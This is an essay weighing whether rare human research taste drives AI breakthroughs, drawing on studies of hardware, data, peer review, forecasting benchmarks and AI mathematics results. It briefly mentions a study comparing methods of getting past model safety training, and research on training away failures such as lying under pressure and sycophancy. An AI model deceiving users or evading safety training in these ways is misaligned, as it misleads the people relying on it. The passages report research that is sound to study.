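An idea's success can also depend on hardware designed for another purpose. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argues that some research ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than their rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks need a very large number of simple calculations that can run at the same time, and ordinary processors do calculations largely one after another. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games, turned out to be good at running many calculations at once.

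The neural network AlexNet showed how much difference compute and data made. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered it in a competition to identify objects in photographs. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled images, using two GPUs for five or six days. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Its basic design dated from the 1980s, although it was larger than the networks of that time and had some newer components.

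AlexNet's success depended heavily on timing, because the same team could not have trained it ten years earlier. Privileged access mattered much less. The two GPUs were consumer products that almost any computer science department could have bought, and a group in Switzerland had already used GPUs to train similar networks and win smaller competitions. The Toronto team stood out for its confidence in an unfashionable method and its skill in programming GPUs for it. Few researchers in image recognition had both, so AlexNet gives some support to premise 2 as well as to the hardware explanation.

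The transformer's history shows the same mixture. Other people had built the parallel chips, but the team removed sequential reading partly to suit those chips. Having suitable hardware counts as luck only if the researchers could not have foreseen that it would matter.

### The right data

AlexNet also needed ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had released in 2009. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, the AI researcher Jack Morris argues that every major breakthrough since then has also depended on a new source of data. By his account, transformers made it possible to learn from the text of the web, reinforcement learning from human feedback added people's judgements of a model's answers, and reasoning models learn from programs that check answers. He thinks the underlying methods existed by the 1990s, and that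 another network design would probably have learned from the same data if nobody had invented the transformer.

If Morris is right, the main obstacle to a breakthrough is the lack of a suitable source of data, and the people who first exploit one get credit for insight. His argument is suggestive, but four cases chosen in hindsight can't establish it. Every method learns from some kind of data, so one could pair almost any breakthrough with a dataset. Also, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, five years before the language-model paper that Morris credits with the breakthrough.

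The measurements above also count against his claim that the choice of network hardly matters. He cites a project in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it matched a transformer trained on the same data, but that shows only that some alternatives can catch up. If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, developers who had stayed with LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to train equally good models on web data.

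Data seems to explain a large part of progress since the transformer. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained small models with different combinations of publicly available training recipes and text datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and newer recipes gave 3.7. On a log scale, data supplied about 65% of the combined gain.

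This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the oldest recipe in the experiment was GPT-2, which was already a transformer. The models were also too small to benefit fully from methods that work best at scale. Large models may gain less from carefully selected data, since they can also learn from mediocre text. Most of the newer collections were better selections from the same archive of web pages, so the experiment measures the value of filtering and provides little evidence about Morris's new sources.

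Data filtering is still a useful example of valuable research. Dwarkesh reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said many of these improvements look like things an automated researcher could find by training on different data and comparing the results. If so, much recent progress came from work that was laborious and expensive but not especially hard to think of.

### Where a researcher works

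Evidence from universities helps show whether scientists' lasting advantages come from themselves or from their institutions, which citation records could not show. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Samuel Way and colleagues (2019) studied 2,453 early-career computer scientists at all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates in the subject. They compared matched pairs, such as two people who trained at similarly prestigious universities but then worked in departments of different prestige.

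Way and colleagues found that the prestige of researchers' current workplace predicted how many papers they went on to publish, but the prestige of the place where they trained did not. Both predicted citations. They also tested whether leading departments hired more productive people or were better at keeping them, and found that the working environment predicted later output better than either. However, jobs were not assigned at random. A hiring committee may notice promise that doesn't yet show in a publication record, and matching cannot remove that difference.

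In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Sam Zhang and colleagues (2022) later identified group size as a likely cause. They combined employment, publication and survey records for 78,802 faculty members at 262 American universities. Faculty at prestigious universities had more funded doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and therefore led larger groups. Their extra productivity came mainly from papers written with group members, and mainly in disciplines where group work is normal. The number of papers faculty wrote without group members rose little with prestige. If greater talent were the main cause, it should have shown in those papers too.

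These studies make it likely that some of a scientist's stable advantage comes from their position. They are weaker evidence about the exceptional ideas in premise 2, because they mostly explain differences in the number of papers. More papers mean more chances of a very valuable one, as in the best-of-*N* calculation, but a larger group could also produce many more ordinary papers. The distinction between more papers and exceptional ideas matters for AI because extra labour is easier to supply than exceptional judgement.

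### Choosing what to scale

A defender of premise 2 can accept all of this and still reply that somebody has to decide to use scarce compute on an unproven idea, and that many people who had the compute chose not to.

Events in the two years between Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla support this reply. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, DeepMind trained Gopher on about one, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters on about half of one. Chinchilla was trained on 20. All of these companies could have afforded to check the rule before they relied on it. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of his models, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to using a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. A careful researcher could have found the last two, which are mistakes of method, without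 a large budget.

GPT-3 is an even better example. Google had invented the transformer, but T5, its largest published language model at the time, had 11 billion parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion. Access to compute can't explain the difference, since Google had at least as much as OpenAI. Lambert had OpenAI's decision to train at that scale in mind when he distinguished GPT-3 from improvements made through routine trial and error.

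Decisions like this are difficult because small tests mislead in both directions. Chinchilla's rule looked worthless at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small experiments and better in large ones. A laboratory that scaled up only the winners of its small tests would miss these methods.

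The value of research taste depends on how many large tests a laboratory can run. Suppose 50 ideas look promising and five of them will work at full scale. A laboratory that tests five at random will find 0.5 successes on average. If its taste triples its success rate, it will find 1.5, the same as a laboratory that tests 15 at random. Compute can therefore substitute for taste, but the substitution costs more when each test is more expensive.

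A famous bet is weak evidence of foresight. With the same numbers, if 20 laboratories each chose one of the 50 ideas at random, an average of two would choose an idea that worked, and their leaders would have a convincing story about why they had believed in it. OpenAI had better grounds for training GPT-3, because Kaplan and colleagues had measured how loss fell with scale and could predict that a larger model would have a lower loss, though not which abilities would come with it. To judge whether people who make such bets can tell good ideas from bad ones, we need to know how often they are right, including about the ideas they turned down.

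## Whether anyone can recognise a valuable idea in advance

The sceptic still has a good reply to the evidence on luck, timing and compute, which is that the rare ability is choosing among ideas rather than having them. Two of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed saw choosing as the bottleneck. Premise 2 then becomes a claim about research taste.

Some of the evidence against the original claim does not count against this version. Multiple discovery, for example, suggests that several people can have the same idea, but not that they can all tell it deserves years of work. Leading laboratories also seem to let people, rather than AI agents, choose what to work on. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of the agents used inside four of these laboratories. METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas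 or budgets, though the reason might be caution rather than the agents' lack of ability.

The new version is also easier to test, because if some experts can foresee which ideas will prove valuable, researchers can measure how far AI systems fall short of those experts. If nobody can, AI systems are at no disadvantage in choosing ideas.

### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a researcher has 20 ideas and can test only one. The natural logarithm of an idea's value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, a somewhat wider spread than Radicchi and colleagues found for citations. The researcher forecasts each idea's value and tests the one with the highest forecast.

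The highest of 20 forecasts is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the forecasts have a correlation of *r* with the truth, only a fraction *r* of that lead carries over to the idea's real value. On average, the logarithm of its value is *r* × 1.87 × 1.5 higher than that of a random idea. With a correlation of 0.3, the difference is 0.84, so the chosen idea is typically worth about 2.3 times as much as a random one (e^0.84 ≈ 2.3). With a correlation of 0.6, it is typically worth 5.4 times as much.

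| Correlation of forecast with true value | Pairs of ideas ranked correctly | Typical value of the chosen idea (random pick = 1) | Random ideas to test for an equally good best result | Chance that the chosen idea is in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 2.3 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 5.4 | 4 or 5 | 8% |
| 1 | 100% | 16 | 20 | 18% |

The second column comes from a standard formula, 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, and is useful because most tests of AI systems report how often they pick the better of two ideas. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and an accuracy of 60% is enough to more than double the value of an experiment.

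Foresight is more valuable if Premise 1 is true. With the narrower spread found for citations, the same two forecasters would gain only 1.9-fold and 3.6-fold. A sceptic can therefore argue that an AI system with poor taste loses more when the tail is heavier.

But extra tests can substitute for taste, as in the earlier example of 50 promising ideas. The fourth column gives the number of tests needed. An AI system with no foresight could match the forecaster with a correlation of 0.6 by testing four or five ideas at random and keeping the best, provided the tests are accurate. Even the better forecaster picks a top-1% idea only 8% of the time. Perfect foresight would raise that only to 18%, because most sets of 20 ideas don't contain a top-1% idea.

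### Reviewers and later citations

Conference reviewers make judgements of this kind every year, with the large advantage of seeing the finished paper and its results. As chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees, an experiment they revisited in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 36% of the papers and had only 24% of their accepted papers in common.

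The two committees' average scores for each paper had a correlation of 0.55. After adjusting for reviewers who score everything high or low, Cortes and Lawrence attributed half of the variation in individual scores to opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Later chairs repeated the experiment in 2021. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) again found that about half of the accepted papers would change if a new committee chose them. *The Review Lottery* (2026) puts the overall rate of disagreement in 2021 at 23%.

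Reviewers could agree with each other and still be wrong about a paper's future, so Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with citations about seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the quality score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' separate judgements of whether each paper might have a major impact had a slightly higher correlation, 0.16. The best predictor, at 0.25, was how confident reviewers were in their reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers find easier to use and cite.

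Reviewers could have some foresight despite the correlation of 0.05, because the sample contained only papers the same reviewers had accepted, and a score predicts less when all the scores are high. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere and found a correlation of 0.22. A correlation of 0.25 across all submissions would shrink to about 0.13 among the top quarter by score and about 0.19 among the rest. Both are within two standard errors of the measured figures, so reviewers' foresight may have been not far below that in the table's second row.

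That foresight seems to have been mostly about which papers were poor. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was good at identifying those but not the good ones, and one rejected paper has since collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Premise 2 concerns the best ideas, so it depends on the ability to recognise good work. The test isn't entirely fair to reviewers, however, because NeurIPS also asked them to score rigour and clarity, and a rigorous paper on a narrow subject may deserve both a high score and few citations.

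### Forecasting experimental results

Measured results are a more objective standard. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that had been compared in the same paper, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked which method had done better on most of that paper's benchmarks.

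Wen and colleagues gave 45 of these pairs to 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority view in each group of five was right on 48.9% of the pairs overall, no better than guessing. Together, the most accurate researchers on each topic, who could be identified only afterwards, were right on 60.0%. If all 25 had guessed, the most accurate in each group would together have been right on about 69% of the pairs, so the 60.0% isn't a sign of exceptional talent.

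Leading AI models did no better than guessing either. Wen and colleagues then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search older papers, and the resulting system was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Each pair included at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended, so it could not simply have remembered the outcomes. It was also not easily misled by superficial cues. For example, its accuracy held up when Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas.

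The system's lead over the experts is less certain than its score on the full set. On the 45 pairs that both judged, the system was right on 29 and the experts' majority vote on 22, a gap of only seven. The experts also spent minutes judging from summaries, whereas a researcher choosing a project can think for weeks and run small trials. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, the system got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

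Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar improvement from a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. Many pairs compare ideas from different papers, which Wen and colleagues avoided because differences in experimental setup can decide the winner. Still, both studies suggest that models can learn this kind of foresight from past results, so a model's failure to show it without training is weak evidence for premise 3.

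Experts find proposals even harder to judge when the ideas are new and untried. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, who each carried out one randomly assigned idea and spent an average of 103 hours on it. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the other 24. Expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from had scored the proposals, and another group scored the finished projects.

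On a ten-point scale, reviewers rated the AI ideas above the human ones as proposals (5.4 to 4.6) but below them as finished projects (3.4 to 4.0). The difference between the finished projects could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell more. Both sets of scores are reviewers' opinions, but those who reviewed the finished projects had results to go on. They considered weak baselines, poor metrics and high costs, while reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work.

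The two sets of overall scores had a correlation of 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With only 19 human ideas, the true correlation for that group could be anywhere from about −0.3 to nearly 0.6, so the study can't show that experts lack foresight, though it shows that a fluent proposal can mislead them. Training an AI system to please reviewers of proposals might therefore produce more attractive proposals without better research. The ideas were also all prompting techniques, which take little effort to try and may be unlike the ideas that matter most.

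Kanke comes closest to testing the repaired argument on current systems. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper they proposed five small experiments, forecast whether each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five. They did this once as a single agent and once as a team. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. Studies that run only the top-ranked ones can't show what the others would have achieved.

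Three AI auditors judged the results, other models checked for earlier work, and together they rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. The agents were worse at choosing the best experiment. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke could not show that it was better than running the experiment the agent wrote down first. This fits the sceptic's claim that generating ideas is the easy part. But each experiment had to run in 45 minutes on one chip, and the auditors rated value only from 0 to 3, so the study could not have found one idea hundreds of times as valuable as another. No human expert ranked the same experiments, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have chosen better.

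### Agreement with other researchers

When no experiment can quickly settle an idea's worth, benchmark developers often rely on experts' preferences. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that Anthropic published in August 2026, does this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

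The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. For some pairs, this estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

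Most of the models scored near chance, and the lowest was right on about 41% of the pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60%. That score is hard to interpret by itself, because Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 random guessers would also be expected to score about 60% on 92 pairs. But Fable 5's score seems not to be all luck, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort and reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

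Those figures imply that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. In these pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models put too much weight on how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Part of the gap between models and people therefore comes from a correctable bias rather than a lack of taste.

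Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without selecting for confidence, which is barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher still felt strongly confident about after discussion, and to 77% only in the final selection of clear-cut pairs. The models had no discussion partner. The comparison therefore shows that models do worse than people on cases where people tend to agree, but gives little evidence about the larger number of cases where people don't.

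In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the work that four research communities published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature and 18% at matching the ideas. They found the right general directions but seldom the specific approaches that people pursued. This comparison measures how well models predict a community's choices rather than how well they predict value, so a model would get no credit for proposing a breakthrough that nobody else was working on.

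Anthropic has also tested judgement during research, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour before getting back on track (*When AI builds itself*, June 2026). Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestions (November 2025) 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's (April 2026) 64% of the time.

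This is evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when they had gone wrong. On another 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview did as well as that average, it would beat researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were like the detours. The test also covers only choices within a project, such as what to check next when a training run crashes. Anthropic says that people still have the advantage in choosing which problems matter, but expects that this may be another skill that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire.

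### Why the yardsticks disagree

In another small test, leading models from late 2025 compared the core ideas of 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Their rankings poorly predicted how quickly the papers had gained citations, and weaker models did about equally badly. All of the papers already had at least 20 citations, so the sample, like the accepted papers at NeurIPS, left out the failures.

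A model could do badly on such a test and still be good at predicting experiments. A method that slightly outperforms others on benchmarks in a neglected area gets few citations, while a convenient dataset can get thousands without outperforming anything. Researchers may also prefer a proposal because it addresses a serious risk, even if they think it will probably fail. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly without choosing well.

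The discussions that Baig and colleagues recorded show that experts' preferences mix predictions with priorities. In 23% of cases, researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. An experiment could show who was right. In 21%, they gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success, which no experiment can settle. In a further 17%, they disagreed because somebody had misread the proposal. An AI system that fails to match one researcher's preference may therefore have worse foresight, different priorities or a better understanding of the text.

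AI systems have so far done best where measured results provide both the training examples and the score. This is roughly what Lambert's argument about narrow signals would predict, so it gives the sceptic some support, though the experts' poor performance on the same task limits it. If people can't forecast even the outcome of a benchmark comparison, it is not obvious why they would be better at forecasting an idea's importance over ten years, where they get much less feedback.

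### Foresight about exceptional ideas

A defender of premise 2 can reply that all of these tests use ordinary ideas. Wen and colleagues count a method that wins narrowly the same as one that halves the cost of training, so a forecaster could be right 77% of the time and still miss every idea in the tail. Conversely, someone good only at spotting rare breakthroughs would look unremarkable in these studies, just as a scientist good only at making them would have an ordinary *Q*.

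The defender can also say that the tests used the wrong experts. Premise 2 requires only that a few people have foresight, and a group of five researchers per topic or ten early-career safety researchers is unlikely to include someone with a one-in-a-thousand gift. A few experts could do much better than chance even if the average expert doesn't. But this defence weakens the sceptic's case, because if most working researchers can't choose well, an AI system that chooses at chance is no worse at it than the people who now do most of the research.

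A convincing test would need many experts, including those with the best reputations for taste, to record forecasts about untested ideas. Someone would then have to test every idea, as Kanke did, and weight each forecast by how valuable the idea turned out to be. A simpler version, in which 100 experts judged 200 pairs of ideas, would still be informative. If everyone guessed, the luckiest expert would be right on about 59% of the pairs, so an expert with the 70% accuracy that corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 would stand out. AI systems could judge the same pairs, and the difference in accuracy would show the size of their disadvantage.

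## What AI research systems have produced

Premise 3 is that current AI systems and their near successors lack the ability needed to produce the most valuable ideas. The usual reason given is that very few people have that ability. This inference assumes that whatever is rare among people is also hard for machines.

The number of people who can do something is weak evidence of how hard it is to build a machine that can, because it reflects how people differ from one another. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but a cheap calculator does it instantly. Almost everyone can recognise a friend's face, but computers couldn't do this reliably until decades after they could do arithmetic. Premise 3 therefore needs evidence from AI systems themselves.

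### Rare abilities in mathematics

In July 2025, an OpenAI language model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Asher (2025) noted on a mathematicians' forum that the model had no internet access or tools and about as much time as the students, though it was unclear how much computing power it used. Among people, a gold medal indicates very rare ability and better than usual research prospects.

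A teenager who wins a gold medal in a mathematics competition probably has other strengths that help in research, such as curiosity and persistence, but an AI model trained on huge numbers of mathematics problems might get the same score without them. AI systems may easily acquire abilities that are rare in humans and still lack abilities that most researchers take for granted.

Research problems are a harder test, and early claims that AI had solved them were unreliable. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had only found existing solutions, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had listed them as open because he didn't know they had been solved.

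In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model settled a famous open problem. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the model disproved his conjectured answer. OpenAI (2026) quotes a textbook that calls this possibly the best-known problem in its branch of geometry. Mathematicians had published numerous papers and partial results on it without settling it. The model succeeded even though whatever ability this took was extremely rare among people.

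Few of the other early successes were as impressive. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems that AI systems had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. A small change to a known technique can sometimes solve even a famous problem, if everyone has missed it.

What a success implies for premise 3 also depends on how it came about. A system doesn't need research taste if it makes thousands of attempts and a reliable program picks out the one that works. If people chose the problem, they may have supplied the rarest ability themselves. A result can also be correct but worthless, and premise 1 is about value.

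### Automatic checking

Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. But a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Checking is much less certain without such a tool. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge made up of questions from mathematicians' own research whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought, after hearing from experts, that at least five of its attempts were probably correct, but it had been confident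 about another that turned out to be wrong. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited thirty referees to judge the answers. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer.

Reliably checking a proof doesn't show how many other attempts failed. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results with Lean proofs and put the computing cost of the solutions at about $2,000. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compared this to a lottery winner mentioning only the price of the winning ticket. The proofs are equally valid whatever they cost, but a forecaster needs to know how often such attempts succeed.

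### A test that counts the failures

Epoch AI designed the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, to answer that question. Bloom selected the 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting among those still open on his website in August. He required that a solution, if a person had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI model made one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models worked without human help and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean, which they could use to test drafts.

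A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and variations in the set-up, and it solved five in total. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts at over $220,000.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
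|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

The cheapest successful attempts at the five conjectures cost about $1,600 in total. Including the failures raises the cost of the five solutions by a factor of about 140, so the cost of successful attempts alone can greatly understate the cost of finding a solution.

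Repeated attempts explain only some of these successes. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so it didn't need luck, though it did have Lean to catch its mistakes. It needed three attempts to produce one proof for each of problems 548 and 571. For the 56 conjectures in the last row, the average success rate is probably below 2% per attempt. The odds of success depended mostly on the problem, whereas the best-of-*N* formula assumes that every attempt has the same odds.

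Problem 1, for example, concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction got the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small if *n* is large enough.

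The score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages when written as ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a background result that Lean's library lacked.

These solutions are correct and answer questions that mathematicians already cared about. Their influence is still unknown because, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, nobody has properly digested the proofs yet. The two also stress that the benchmark tests the ability to solve problems, not to find them. Erdős and Bloom found the problems, and some mathematicians consider finding problems the harder part of research.

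### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The benchmark result soon looked out of date. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many through a single OpenAI release. In August, Bloom had estimated that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts from an unnamed, unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a publication. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so this figure isn't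 quite a success rate.

Verification is incomplete. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others, because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The most famous claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Mathematicians had not confirmed this proof, according to IBTimes Australia's early report, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of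 Breakthroughs*.

Correct results can still differ greatly in value. Imperial College London number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A proof that nobody can follow settles a question but gives other researchers little to build on.

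The best evidence that some of the results are valuable is that they overlap with Bloom's list. Bloom chose his conjectures before OpenAI published anything, so OpenAI and its admirers could not have picked them as important afterwards.

It is less clear who chose the other problems. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the release is some evidence that AI systems can find problems as well as solve them. But a model that sets its own questions can also choose easy ones, so Sutherland's request that OpenAI publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve also matters here.

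It can also be hard to tell whether an idea came from an AI system. In September, OpenAI announced that the same model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. A Lean proof can't settle such a dispute, because it shows only that an argument is valid.

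### AI research with a score to improve

AI researchers mostly test methods by experiment rather than by proof. Their closest equivalent to a proof checker is a benchmark score, which is quick to compute but can be noisy or measure the wrong thing.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents scores of this kind. They studied ten alignment failures (unwanted behaviours in AI models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed training methods. The agents tested each method on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, then used the scores to plan the next attempt, repeating this for up to 48 hours. They could see one another's results but not the test questions.

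For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the gains did not come only from fitting one set of questions. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

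Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both reduced the unwanted behaviour and passed a check for damage to the model's other abilities. A second attempt might have fixed that. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods for each failure, compared with about four human ideas. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues add that the 28 people may not represent the strongest researchers, who might have had more time and better resources at a leading laboratory.

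The agents also scored about the same in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. For this kind of work, a lack of good starting ideas evidently wasn't what limited them. But they seldom looked far for ideas. Of the methods they proposed for addressing excessive agreement with users, 98% were variations on one approach, which built on earlier published work.

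People chose which failures to study and which benchmarks to use, and methods were selected by their scores. The results are useful if lower scores on these tests mean safer behaviour in real use, which remains unproven. They show that AI systems can do valuable research by trying many modest ideas, but provide little evidence about exceptional ideas.

### AI research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on work that no program could grade. The research questions came from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the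 agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of two and one out of six. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including fixing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted the agents would get stuck on errors.

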